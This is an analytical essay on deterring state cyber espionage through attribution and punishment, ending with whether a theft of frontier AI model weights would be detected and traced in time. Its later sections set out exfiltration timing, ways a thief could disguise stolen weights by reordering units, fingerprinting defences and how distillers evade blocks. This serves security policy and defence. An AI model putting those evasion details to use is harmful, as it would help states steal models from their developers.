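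The attacker's leaders estimate all these quantities themselves, so an investigative method they have never heard of cannot deter them. They may also care little about a penalty that arrives years later.

### Are valuable targets easier to protect?

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that intruders are more likely to be identified and punished when the target is more valuable. An intruder who wants something well guarded has to prepare for longer and take more steps, and can make a mistake at each one. The victim's government will also spend more on finding the culprit and accept more risk in punishing them. Lindsay therefore expected many anonymous attacks on minor targets and few on major ones.

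The evidence supports the argument about identification fairly well. Governments put great effort into investigating the SolarWinds and Democratic National Committee intrusions, and named a Russian agency in both. But the known cases are biased towards Lindsay's view, because outsiders never hear of a major theft that nobody discovered.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker for espionage than for destructive attacks. Washington never formally blamed China for the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which were some of the most sensitive the American government held. Officials said hackers tied to China were still breaking into American agencies' systems in late 2026. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, spent years inside American utilities and is not known to have cut off anyone's power or water. Fear of retaliation could explain that, but so could the lack of a war in which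 cutting them off would be useful.

### When knowing the culprit does not help

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a "blame game" with one attacker and one victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame, for instance because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would embarrass them at a bad moment, while others lose nothing if they are blamed.

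A victim that cannot tell which kind it faces should blame the attacker only if

*probability that the attacker is vulnerable > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)*

Here *g* is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* is what it loses by staying silent. If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises *n* to 3, the threshold falls to about 17%. Edwards and colleagues give a similar explanation for the American accusation against Russia in October 2016. Public pressure had made silence more damaging, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

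A vulnerable attacker holds back if it expects to be blamed and would lose more from the blame than it would gain from the attack. If it is unsure how much the victim knows, it may compare the gain with the loss from blame multiplied by the probability that the victim knows enough to blame it, a shorter version of the deterrence condition. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's investigators are.

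Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and that it can deter attacks only by reducing what the attacker gains or increasing what the attacker loses. That seems too strong even for their own model, where a vulnerable attacker may hold back because it suspects a hesitant victim knows more than it shows. But they are right that attribution is useless against a state with nothing to lose. They suggest that China was in roughly this position over industrial secrets, because the United States had more secrets worth stealing than China did and could not easily retaliate in kind.

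### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues model a defender that several states might attack. The defender sees only an imperfect signal of who attacked, so it can miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong state. It retaliates when it is sure enough who was responsible.

When one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and other states less, so the others can attack more safely even if the states never cooperate. Baliga and colleagues see an example in Russia's attacks disguised as North Korean or Iranian, since both countries already had a reputation for hacking.

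In the model, better detection strengthens deterrence if the defender can identify the newly detected attackers about as well as the others, but it can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Better sensors then let it detect them all, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks.

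| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| Iran's confidence when an attack looks Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's confidence when an attack looks Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| When Iran retaliates | After either signal | Never |
| How often Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 100% |

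Iran can no longer trust the signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. Some of these attacks look Israeli, so Iran also loses confidence in the signs of an Israeli attack and stops retaliating against Israel.

The example proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show that it is common, because Iran's confidence in the Israeli signal started barely above its threshold. The effect also requires confusion between different states. If new sensors revealed hundreds of intrusions through a relay network that only Chinese groups use, a government might be unable to tell the groups apart and still confidently blame China.

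Better identification can also backfire. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. If a later attack comes from a North Korean server but investigators don't find the snippet, the United States may hesitate to retaliate, although it would have done so before the discovery. North Korea then has less to fear from attacks in which the snippet isn't found.

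In the model, a new means of retaliation always helps the defender if it is harsher than all the existing ones, but a milder one can weaken deterrence. If a government can impose sanctions with little harm to itself, an attacker may expect sanctions where it would once have feared something worse. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, though that policy may need to include less retaliation for attacks whose origin is very unclear.

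In the model, a defender who is certain of the culprit always wants to retaliate. American policy towards China in 2025 and 2026 is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

### Did charges and an agreement reduce Chinese commercial spying?

The best historical test of deterrence began in May 2014, when the United States charged five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit Mandiant had linked to APT1. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and that summer officials told reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

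Chinese intrusions appeared to fall. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and Reuters reported a drop of about 90% in two years. The decline began around the middle of 2014, which fits the timing of the charges but is more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it.

Publicity alone is a less likely cause. Mandiant named Unit 61398 in February 2013, but *The New York Times* reported in May that the unit had resumed its attacks after three quiet months. The new pressures in 2014 and 2015 were criminal charges against officers and possible sanctions on large companies, shortly before a summit that Xi wanted to succeed.

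However, several other things were happening in China at the same time:

- **Military reorganisation.** Xi was fighting corruption in the army, which may have stopped officers from hacking for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 the army also moved its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. That move came too late to have started the decline but may have prolonged it.
- **Different hackers.** The Ministry of State Security and its contractors took over more of the work. A count of known army groups would then fall even if the total amount of theft did not.
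- **Greater stealth.** Fewer, more careful intrusions could have brought in as much as many clumsy ones, and security companies would have seen fewer of them.

There is good evidence that some of the theft continued. CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of APT10, which they linked to the ministry's Tianjin bureau. They alleged that since about 2014, including throughout the apparent lull, the group had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers and using that access to steal from those firms.

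By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect. Edwards and colleagues mention the earlier drop as a possible example of an attacker being vulnerable to exposure, but also write that the charges may have had little effect on the officers or their government.

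The charges and the threat of sanctions probably contributed to the decline, since they fit its timing and the diplomacy better than publicity does. But we cannot separate their effect from that of the reforms using FireEye's count, and any effect they had was largely gone within about three years.

In a chapter of Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, the American naval officer Scott Collard notes that serious incidents have increased and infers that public attribution, as currently practised, does not curb them. The trend is weak evidence for that, because incidents might have increased even more if governments had not accused anyone.

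### Sanctions imposed on Russia

The British and European sanctions of 13 July 2026 were a deliberate response to sabotage. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations. The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026) reports that they included three senior GRU figures: Vyacheslav Stafeyev, Ivan Senin and Ivan Kasyanenko. The European Union sanctioned nine people and four organisations, including intelligence officers, criminals, activist hackers and companies, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026).

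Not all of these listings concerned hacking. Britain listed 14 targets under the cyber sanctions rules and ten connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian influence operation, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. The EU listed 12 of its 13 targets under its cyber rules and the other, a GRU officer, under separate rules on destabilising activities.

The EU's measures freeze assets and ban travel, as Koroleva (2026) describes in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. They hurt a company with European customers, or a criminal who holidays in the EU, far more than a general who keeps his money in Moscow and never planned to travel there.

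Russia was also already under extensive sanctions because of its war in Ukraine. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker considers only how much an attack adds to the risk of punishment. If Russian leaders expect more sanctions whatever their hackers do, another package gives them little reason to stop. EEAS says the measures "raise the costs" of Russia's activities. It offers no evidence that they have changed Russian behaviour, and less than five months is a short time to find any.

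### Sanctions withheld from China

The United States, by contrast, reportedly limited its response to Salt Typhoon. It had already blamed hackers tied to China and sanctioned a Sichuan company, but the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that it had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security itself, to avoid upsetting a trade truce. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) states that under the truce, reached on 30 October, the United States would not impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods and China would hold off on requiring export licences for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The *Financial Times* also reported that the United States would not introduce major new export controls on China, according to The Standard's *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*.

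The report relied on unnamed officials, but later decisions fit it:

| When | What Washington held back |
|---|---|
| Before a presidential meeting planned for April 2026 | A ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in data centres and a ban on TP-Link routers |
| June 2026 | Export restrictions on the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, which an interagency panel had approved |

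The first row comes from The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* and the second from Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Not all of these measures were meant to punish hacking, but they show that the administration avoided antagonising Beijing on technology more generally. American regulators also loosened domestic defences. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to withdraw telephone-company security rules prompted by Salt Typhoon.

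The truce was still in force a year later. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended its pause on curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony in late November, despite new American limits on chips.

Edwards and colleagues had described much the same situation years earlier. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to get a fishing captain released, Japan knew who was responsible but did not accuse China directly, because it had no good way to respond. In the Salt Typhoon case, the United States had already made the accusation but gave up the punishment. The chance of identification was close to 100%, but the expected penalty for the ministry was still small.

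Some American responses continued despite the truce. In 2026 prosecutors obtained Xu Zewei's extradition from Italy, and the FBI seized QTFY's domains. Police and prosecutors could apparently still act against individual hackers and their tools while the White House held back measures that would hurt China's economy or its main spy agency.

### A drop in Chinese activity in 2026

The security company Trellix detected 41.4% less activity by Chinese state hackers from April to September 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* that Trellix's researchers linked the drop to China's changing intelligence priorities, such as a greater interest in Western battlefield technology, but warned that the hackers might have changed their targets or servers, or become harder to detect.

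Fear of attribution is a poor explanation for most of the drop. The American government did not expose QTFY until 26 August, nearly five months into the six-month period, and it withheld its stronger penalties throughout. Trellix found that the numbers broadly followed Chinese military and coastguard activity around Taiwan, including a slight rise from June to July, though the truce might have made China more cautious.

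A single company's count also depends on where it has customers. Turkey accounted for 37.1% of the state-backed activity that Trellix detected, almost as much as the United States, while Germany, in third place, accounted for 4.4%. These shares probably reflect where Trellix has customers more than the hackers' interests. Even after the drop, Trellix detected much more Chinese activity than Russian or Iranian.

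### Spying and sabotage

States rarely punish ordinary espionage, because they all do it. When James Clapper called China the leading suspect in the theft of American personnel records in June 2015, he added, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." A government that admires an operation and would have carried it out itself is unlikely to punish it heavily. Spies also have a good chance of staying undetected for months, so two of the four factors are low.

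Commercial theft falls in between. The United States says it does not steal secrets for its companies, and in 2015 China accepted the same rule on paper. But a victim may be unable to tell whether a thief wanted a design for commercial or military use.

Sabotage is harder to hide than theft and easier to condemn. A state that uses it to extract a concession also has to let the victim know what it wants, which gives a clue to its identity that theft does not. All five sabotage cases measured earlier ended in a formal accusation. Even so, Russia's hackers attacked Poland's energy companies in December 2025, after governments had blamed Russia for NotPetya and the Viasat attack and charged Russian officers over the attack on the Winter Olympics. The hackers tried to erase the large heating plant's data and security software stopped them, so the limited damage in Poland does not show restraint.

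Deterrence may still have prevented worse attacks. No state has used hacking to black out a large part of a NATO country, though several probably could try. Nobody can say how much of that is due to fear of retaliation, because outsiders have no evidence of the attacks that governments decided against.

Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, argues that knowing who carried out an attack is not enough for deterrence by punishment. Governments also need time and further knowledge before they can respond, and that discourages them from relying on punishment at all. An intruder waiting in a power company's network, for example, could be planning either spying or sabotage. With Volt Typhoon, American agencies had to judge what the hackers intended as well as whom they worked for.

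### Costs that need no public blame

Intruders can lose something as soon as a victim detects them, even if nobody works out who they are. The victim shuts them out, and security companies publish the traces of their malware and the flaws they used. These losses depend only on detection, so they belong in a separate part of the condition:

*chance of detection × (cost of lost access and tools + chance of identification × chance of a response × cost of the response) > gain from the intrusion*

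At the earlier chances of 50%, 60% and 30%, a response that inflicted a loss of five times the attacker's gain would create an expected loss of 45% of the gain. If detection also destroyed access and tools worth as much as the gain, the expected loss would rise to 95%. In this example, losing access and tools accounts for slightly more of the expected loss than investigations and sanctions combined.

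How much a real group loses depends on how easily it can replace its tools. QTFY's products stopped working when the FBI seized their domains, but a network related to Volt Typhoon's disrupted relay network has kept growing, and AI lets some groups replace exposed malware quickly. The hackers who remain may also be more skilled. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier discusses research suggesting that higher costs have left "perhaps fewer but fiercer predators". A thief who has already copied the files still has them after losing access.

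Governments can also retaliate quietly. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that US Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, on the day of the US midterm elections in November 2018. The target of such an operation can usually guess who is behind it, and the government that ordered it does not have to publish evidence or win over allies. Edwards and colleagues think a counterattack in kind may sometimes be the most suitable response, but they see why the United States might refuse to steal Chinese companies' secrets in return, since that would legitimise the practice it condemns.

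Private warnings are milder. Collard proposes a channel for them modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet officials discussed dangerous encounters between their ships through naval attachés and at annual meetings. Such encounters became much rarer. But both navies wanted to avoid collisions, whereas a state that steals secrets usually wants to keep doing so.

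Most covert retaliation never becomes public, which complicates every attempt to measure deterrence. If a hacking group suddenly becomes inactive, outsiders may credit an indictment or a trade deal when the cause was an operation against the group's servers.

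## Would a theft of model weights be traced in time to matter?

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly reported that a state stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Any answer must therefore be inferred from ordinary espionage, lesser security failures at AI companies, and the copying of models through distillation. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that skilled intruders can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out.

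The known security failures fall short of weight theft. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model remotely. They had used it to reach Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, but did not get the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company probably watches its weights more closely than its contractors' platforms, so this is only modest evidence that it would be slow to notice a theft of weights.

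### What RAND's security levels measure

The usual starting point is a 2024 RAND study on protecting model weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defined five security levels to match. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs. Levels 4 and 5 are for defending against states, and level 5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

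On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that RAND had assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below level 3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had not had access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using chains of unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

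These levels mainly describe whether a thief would succeed. A company that cannot keep a state out might still notice the theft and save enough evidence to trace it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, and several would help investigators. Two people must approve access to the weights, cloud administrators must log in again every hour, and a central monitoring system looks for unusual activity. Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave its network. It withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot judge how well those six work.

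### Is a stolen model harder to hide than stolen documents?

Weights take up far more space than most of what spies steal. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills two terabytes at 16 bits each. A thief can round the numbers to 4 bits each, which usually makes the model somewhat worse, and then has to move only half a terabyte.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
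|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A limit on outgoing data forces the thief to copy the weights more slowly, as in the lower rows of the table. Each day's traffic is then less conspicuous, but defenders have longer to notice it. Even in the slowest case, the compressed copy would be out in 46 days, while spies in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

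The total volume may not stand out either. Half a terabyte equals 100 million answers of five kilobytes each, which a service with hundreds of millions of users may send out in a day. An alarm therefore has to monitor the particular machines that hold the weights and where they send data. It would not detect a thief who carried the files out on a portable drive.

The short list of suspects helps investigators. Few states have hackers good enough to break into a leading AI company, and fewer have the chips to run a frontier model for many users. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state like Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. But it would need far fewer chips to run the model for its own spies and hackers.

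A short list of suspects can also be misleading. American investigators would probably suspect China first, and another state could exploit that by working through a Chinese operation, as Turla worked through Iranian and Pakistani ones. The list might also omit a US ally that wanted the weights.

Insiders are harder to trace to a state than hackers are. An employee who copies files they are already allowed to open needs no malware, command server or relay network, so most of the clues that link intrusions to known groups never exist. Investigators might identify the employee quickly, because few people have access, but they would need messages, payments or a confession to find out who the employee was working for.

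A state could also settle for algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make a model good, instead of the weights. These insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the researchers behind a later RAND study consider them harder to protect than weights. Even an alarm that detected every large file transfer would not catch someone who explained a training method in conversation.

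### Evidence in the stolen model itself

Unlike most stolen documents, a stolen model might still be traceable to its source after the thief puts it to use, because its weights are the product of one particular training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes watermarking and model identification as ways to study how models spread and to trace their outputs, if developers apply them properly and consistently.

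If investigators can obtain the suspect model's file, they can compare its weights with the original's. The correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers is typically within about 1/√*n* of zero. For a million weights that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.5 would be 500 times the typical chance deviation. Real weights have more structure than random numbers, so investigators would first need to measure how strongly the weights of independently trained models correlate. Light retraining usually changes each weight only a little, so a stolen copy would still match the original.

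A thief can disguise a stolen model without retraining it. A model consists of layers of small computing units, and the thief can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. A simple comparison of its weights with the original's then fails. Investigators can instead give both models the same inputs and pair up the units that respond in the same way.

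A developer can also plant a fingerprint that can be checked without access to the weights file. It trains the model to give odd answers to secret questions, then asks a suspect model those questions through an ordinary chat window. If an unrelated model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of giving all the answers to ten questions is 1 in 10³⁰. The developer could also give each data centre a copy with different secret answers, which would show which data centre the weights were stolen from.

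Leaked weights can be traced quickly when they are posted publicly. In January 2024, someone posted a model called "miqu" online, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. He described the leaked copy as watermarked.

A state that stole weights would have little reason to post them online. It could run the model inside a military or intelligence network, where outsiders could not query it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest risk is the theft of models that companies use only internally. Outsiders would not recognise such a model. Anthropic has one, called Model 2, which its staff use heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan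 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Only Anthropic could compare a suspect model with Model 2.

Retraining can also make a stolen model harder to identify. Long further training may erase planted answers, and if a thief uses the stolen model to train a completely new one, the new model's weights will not match the original's. The new model may still write like the original, but so may a model trained on the original's public answers without any theft. If 90% of models derived from stolen weights had a certain habit of phrasing, and 60% of models distilled from public answers had it too, finding the habit would raise the odds of theft over distillation by a factor of only 1.5.

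Even a perfect fingerprint match would not show who stole the model. The company or agency running it might have bought it from the thief or received it from another part of its government. Fingerprints are therefore most useful when combined with spying. If American intelligence obtained a copy from a foreign network, through access like the Dutch had to Cozy Bear, the developer could tell within hours whether it was stolen.

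### How long it took to name the companies behind distillation

The nearest precedent involves distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. Developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own on the answers. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that developers now commonly use the technique to create training data. American companies object when a competitor uses it on their models in breach of the terms of use.

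On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses the companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies got around American firms' regional restrictions through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide who is sending the requests. The agencies say the companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used software that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

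American officials and companies had known about the practice for much of that time:

| When | What happened | Who was named |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft researchers saw people take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API | People allegedly tied to DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the White House's David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation | DeepSeek |
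| February 2026 | New disclosures described the practice on an industrial scale | Chinese AI companies |
| 23 April 2026 | A White House memorandum condemned "industrial-scale campaigns" | Entities "principally based in China" |
| 8 September 2026 | The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory | Six companies |

The first three rows draw on Just Security, and the fourth on CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The agencies took at least 20 months from Microsoft's observation to formally name the companies. That is more than three times the median of about six months in the espionage cases with a known discovery date. If the April memorandum counts as the first attribution, the lag is still almost 16 months, though the memorandum gave a location but no names.

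Even in September, the agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering anything. On Healey's scale of state involvement, knowing about an activity and letting it continue counts as toleration, which is well short of direction.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. DeepSeek may well have distilled all of these models at some point, but the mistake makes the advisory a less reliable source for when it did so.

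The companies moved much faster. On 10 September Anthropic announced that it had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the largest, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic named the culprit about four months after that campaign began. The government was also quick on one point, accusing Moonshot in its advisory of training its Kimi-K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only 91 days earlier.

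Distillation should be easier to trace than theft. The developer receives every question and keeps at least some of the records, whereas a thief can delete logs or wait until the victim does. Distillers also have to keep sending questions. *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined* (Wes, 2026) describes how they switch to another account or supplier when a company blocks one, and suggests tracking the whole campaign instead of single questions. The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that they are less useful as training data. These measures don't work against a thief who already has the weights.

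On the other hand, a break-in is plainly a crime, while distillation may only break a contract. Officials may have taken 20 months partly because they were unsure how seriously to treat distillation. They would probably respond faster to the theft of weights, which give the thief the model's full abilities without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Stopping distillation could also make theft more tempting, because a state that can no longer copy a model cheaply by training on its answers has more to gain from stealing the weights. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models' answers less useful for training, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

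### Would the thief be named while the model was still valuable?

Frontier models go out of date quickly. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic then found that version 5.1 matched or beat it across the company's internal hacking tests, and by November the company had reached version 5.2.

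The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. It had reported in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Past espionage cases suggest roughly how far the frontier would move before a government named the thief. Intruders stay for a median of about four months before they are discovered, and formal attribution takes a median of about six months after that. Adding medians from different sets of cases is not strictly valid, but the total would be around ten months. At Epoch's rate, the best model would by then be almost 12 points ahead of the stolen one, more than twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 set its record. If the intruders stayed for 393 days, the average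 for BRICKSTORM, the total would be about 19 months and the gap about 22 points.

A thief benefits from stealing any model better than one it could build itself, even if that model is not the world's best. The Cipher Brief cites experts who put Chinese AI 7 to 10 months behind American AI after DeepSeek's success. A Chinese agency that stole the latest American model would then have a useful lead over its own country's labs for about that long, and the formal accusation would arrive at around the time the lead ran out. The lead would last longer if the American company had not yet released the model.

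A state could use a stolen model to find flaws in other countries' software, generate training data, or speed up its own research, and the results would outlast the model. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten today's encryption. A thief who obtained such a discovery could read messages it had already collected, and identifying the thief later would not make those messages secret again.

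To stop a theft, defenders therefore have to detect it in much less than ten months. Investigators who catch a thief partway through a 46-day transfer can cut the connection without knowing who is at the other end. Once the whole file has been copied, identifying the thief can help a government retaliate and prepare for what the thief might do, but it can't make the weights secret again.

### What it would take to deter the theft

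A theft is deterred only if the thief expects the punishment to outweigh the gain. As an illustration, give the victim a 50% chance of noticing in time, investigators a 70% chance of then identifying the right state, and the government a 40% chance of responding once they have. The probability of punishment is

*0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14*

The penalty must then be more than about seven times the gain (1 ÷ 0.14). A thief that valued the model at $2 billion would have to expect a penalty of over $14 billion.

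| Chances assumed | Probability of punishment | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.5, identification 0.7, response 0.4 | 14% | 7.1 |
| Identification raised to 0.9 | 18% | 5.6 |
| Detection raised to 0.9 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Response raised to 0.9 | 32% | 3.2 |
| All three at 0.9 | 73% | 1.4 |

With these numbers, a more reliable response would help most and better identification least, because the chance of a response is the smallest of the factors being multiplied and has the most room to rise. Even if investigators always identified the right state, the penalty would have to be five times the gain to deter the theft.

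A 50% chance of detection may be generous, since spies often stay hidden for months and some are never found. Strict access controls and the large transfer a theft would require should make weights safer than an ordinary company's files, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to be ready for state hackers. Another RAND study examines how the government could require better security, and warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

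**Identification.** A 70% chance of identifying the country responsible may be an underestimate, given the short list of suspects and the effort American agencies would make. It may be about right if an insider was involved or if the thief used another state's servers. Investigators would be less likely to identify the agency responsible, but a government can punish a state without knowing which of its agencies did it.

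**Response.** This number depends on politics more than the others do. CNAS notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, and Just Security proposes responding to distillation with escalating steps under existing laws. But in June the administration held back export restrictions on DeepSeek that an interagency panel had already approved. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that a trade truce would protect them again, but they could also conclude that stealing weights would end the truce.

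The three chances may not be independent. A more valuable model would probably get better protection, a larger investigation and a harsher response, as Lindsay's argument about valuable targets suggests. It would also offer the thief a larger gain. Whether deterrence works better for more valuable models depends on whether the protection, investigation and response grow faster than the gain, and nobody has measured that.

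### Does private certainty deter better than public blame?

People who expect deterrence to work can object that public attribution is the wrong measure, because a rival government has more reason to fear what American intelligence knows than what the White House announces. The Dutch caught GRU officers near the OPCW 174 days before they told the public. If American agencies identified a weight thief that long before any announcement, they could act while the stolen model was still better than anything the thief could build.

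They would also have more options than a public accuser. They could disrupt the data centre where the thief ran the model, tighten controls on chips without giving a reason, or warn the other government that they knew. They would not need allies to agree on the wording of an accusation. The thief could never be sure that nobody was watching its network, and Cozy Bear's hackers found out that theirs had been watched.

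If agencies had an 85% chance of privately identifying the thief and a 70% chance of responding in some way, the probability of punishment would rise from 14% to about 30%. The penalty would then need to be only 3.4 times the gain to deter the theft.

But a secret response depends on someone noticing the theft. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be at least twice the gain to deter the theft, even if identification and response are certain. A thief who takes a complete set of weights may never have to return and risk detection again, unlike a spy who wants a steady supply of documents.

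Secret penalties also have to be severe enough to deter theft. Shutting down a server does little harm to a state that has another copy of the weights, and new limits on chips do less harm to a country that already faces many. Secrecy can also mislead the thief. If a government stays silent about years of theft to protect a source, the leaders of the state responsible may conclude that the victim did not know.

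A government could reduce that risk by telling its rivals in advance how it would respond to a theft of weights. Baliga and colleagues found that a defender does better by committing to a policy beforehand. Washington would have to choose a penalty it would be willing to impose even during a trade truce, and based on evidence it might never be able to publish.
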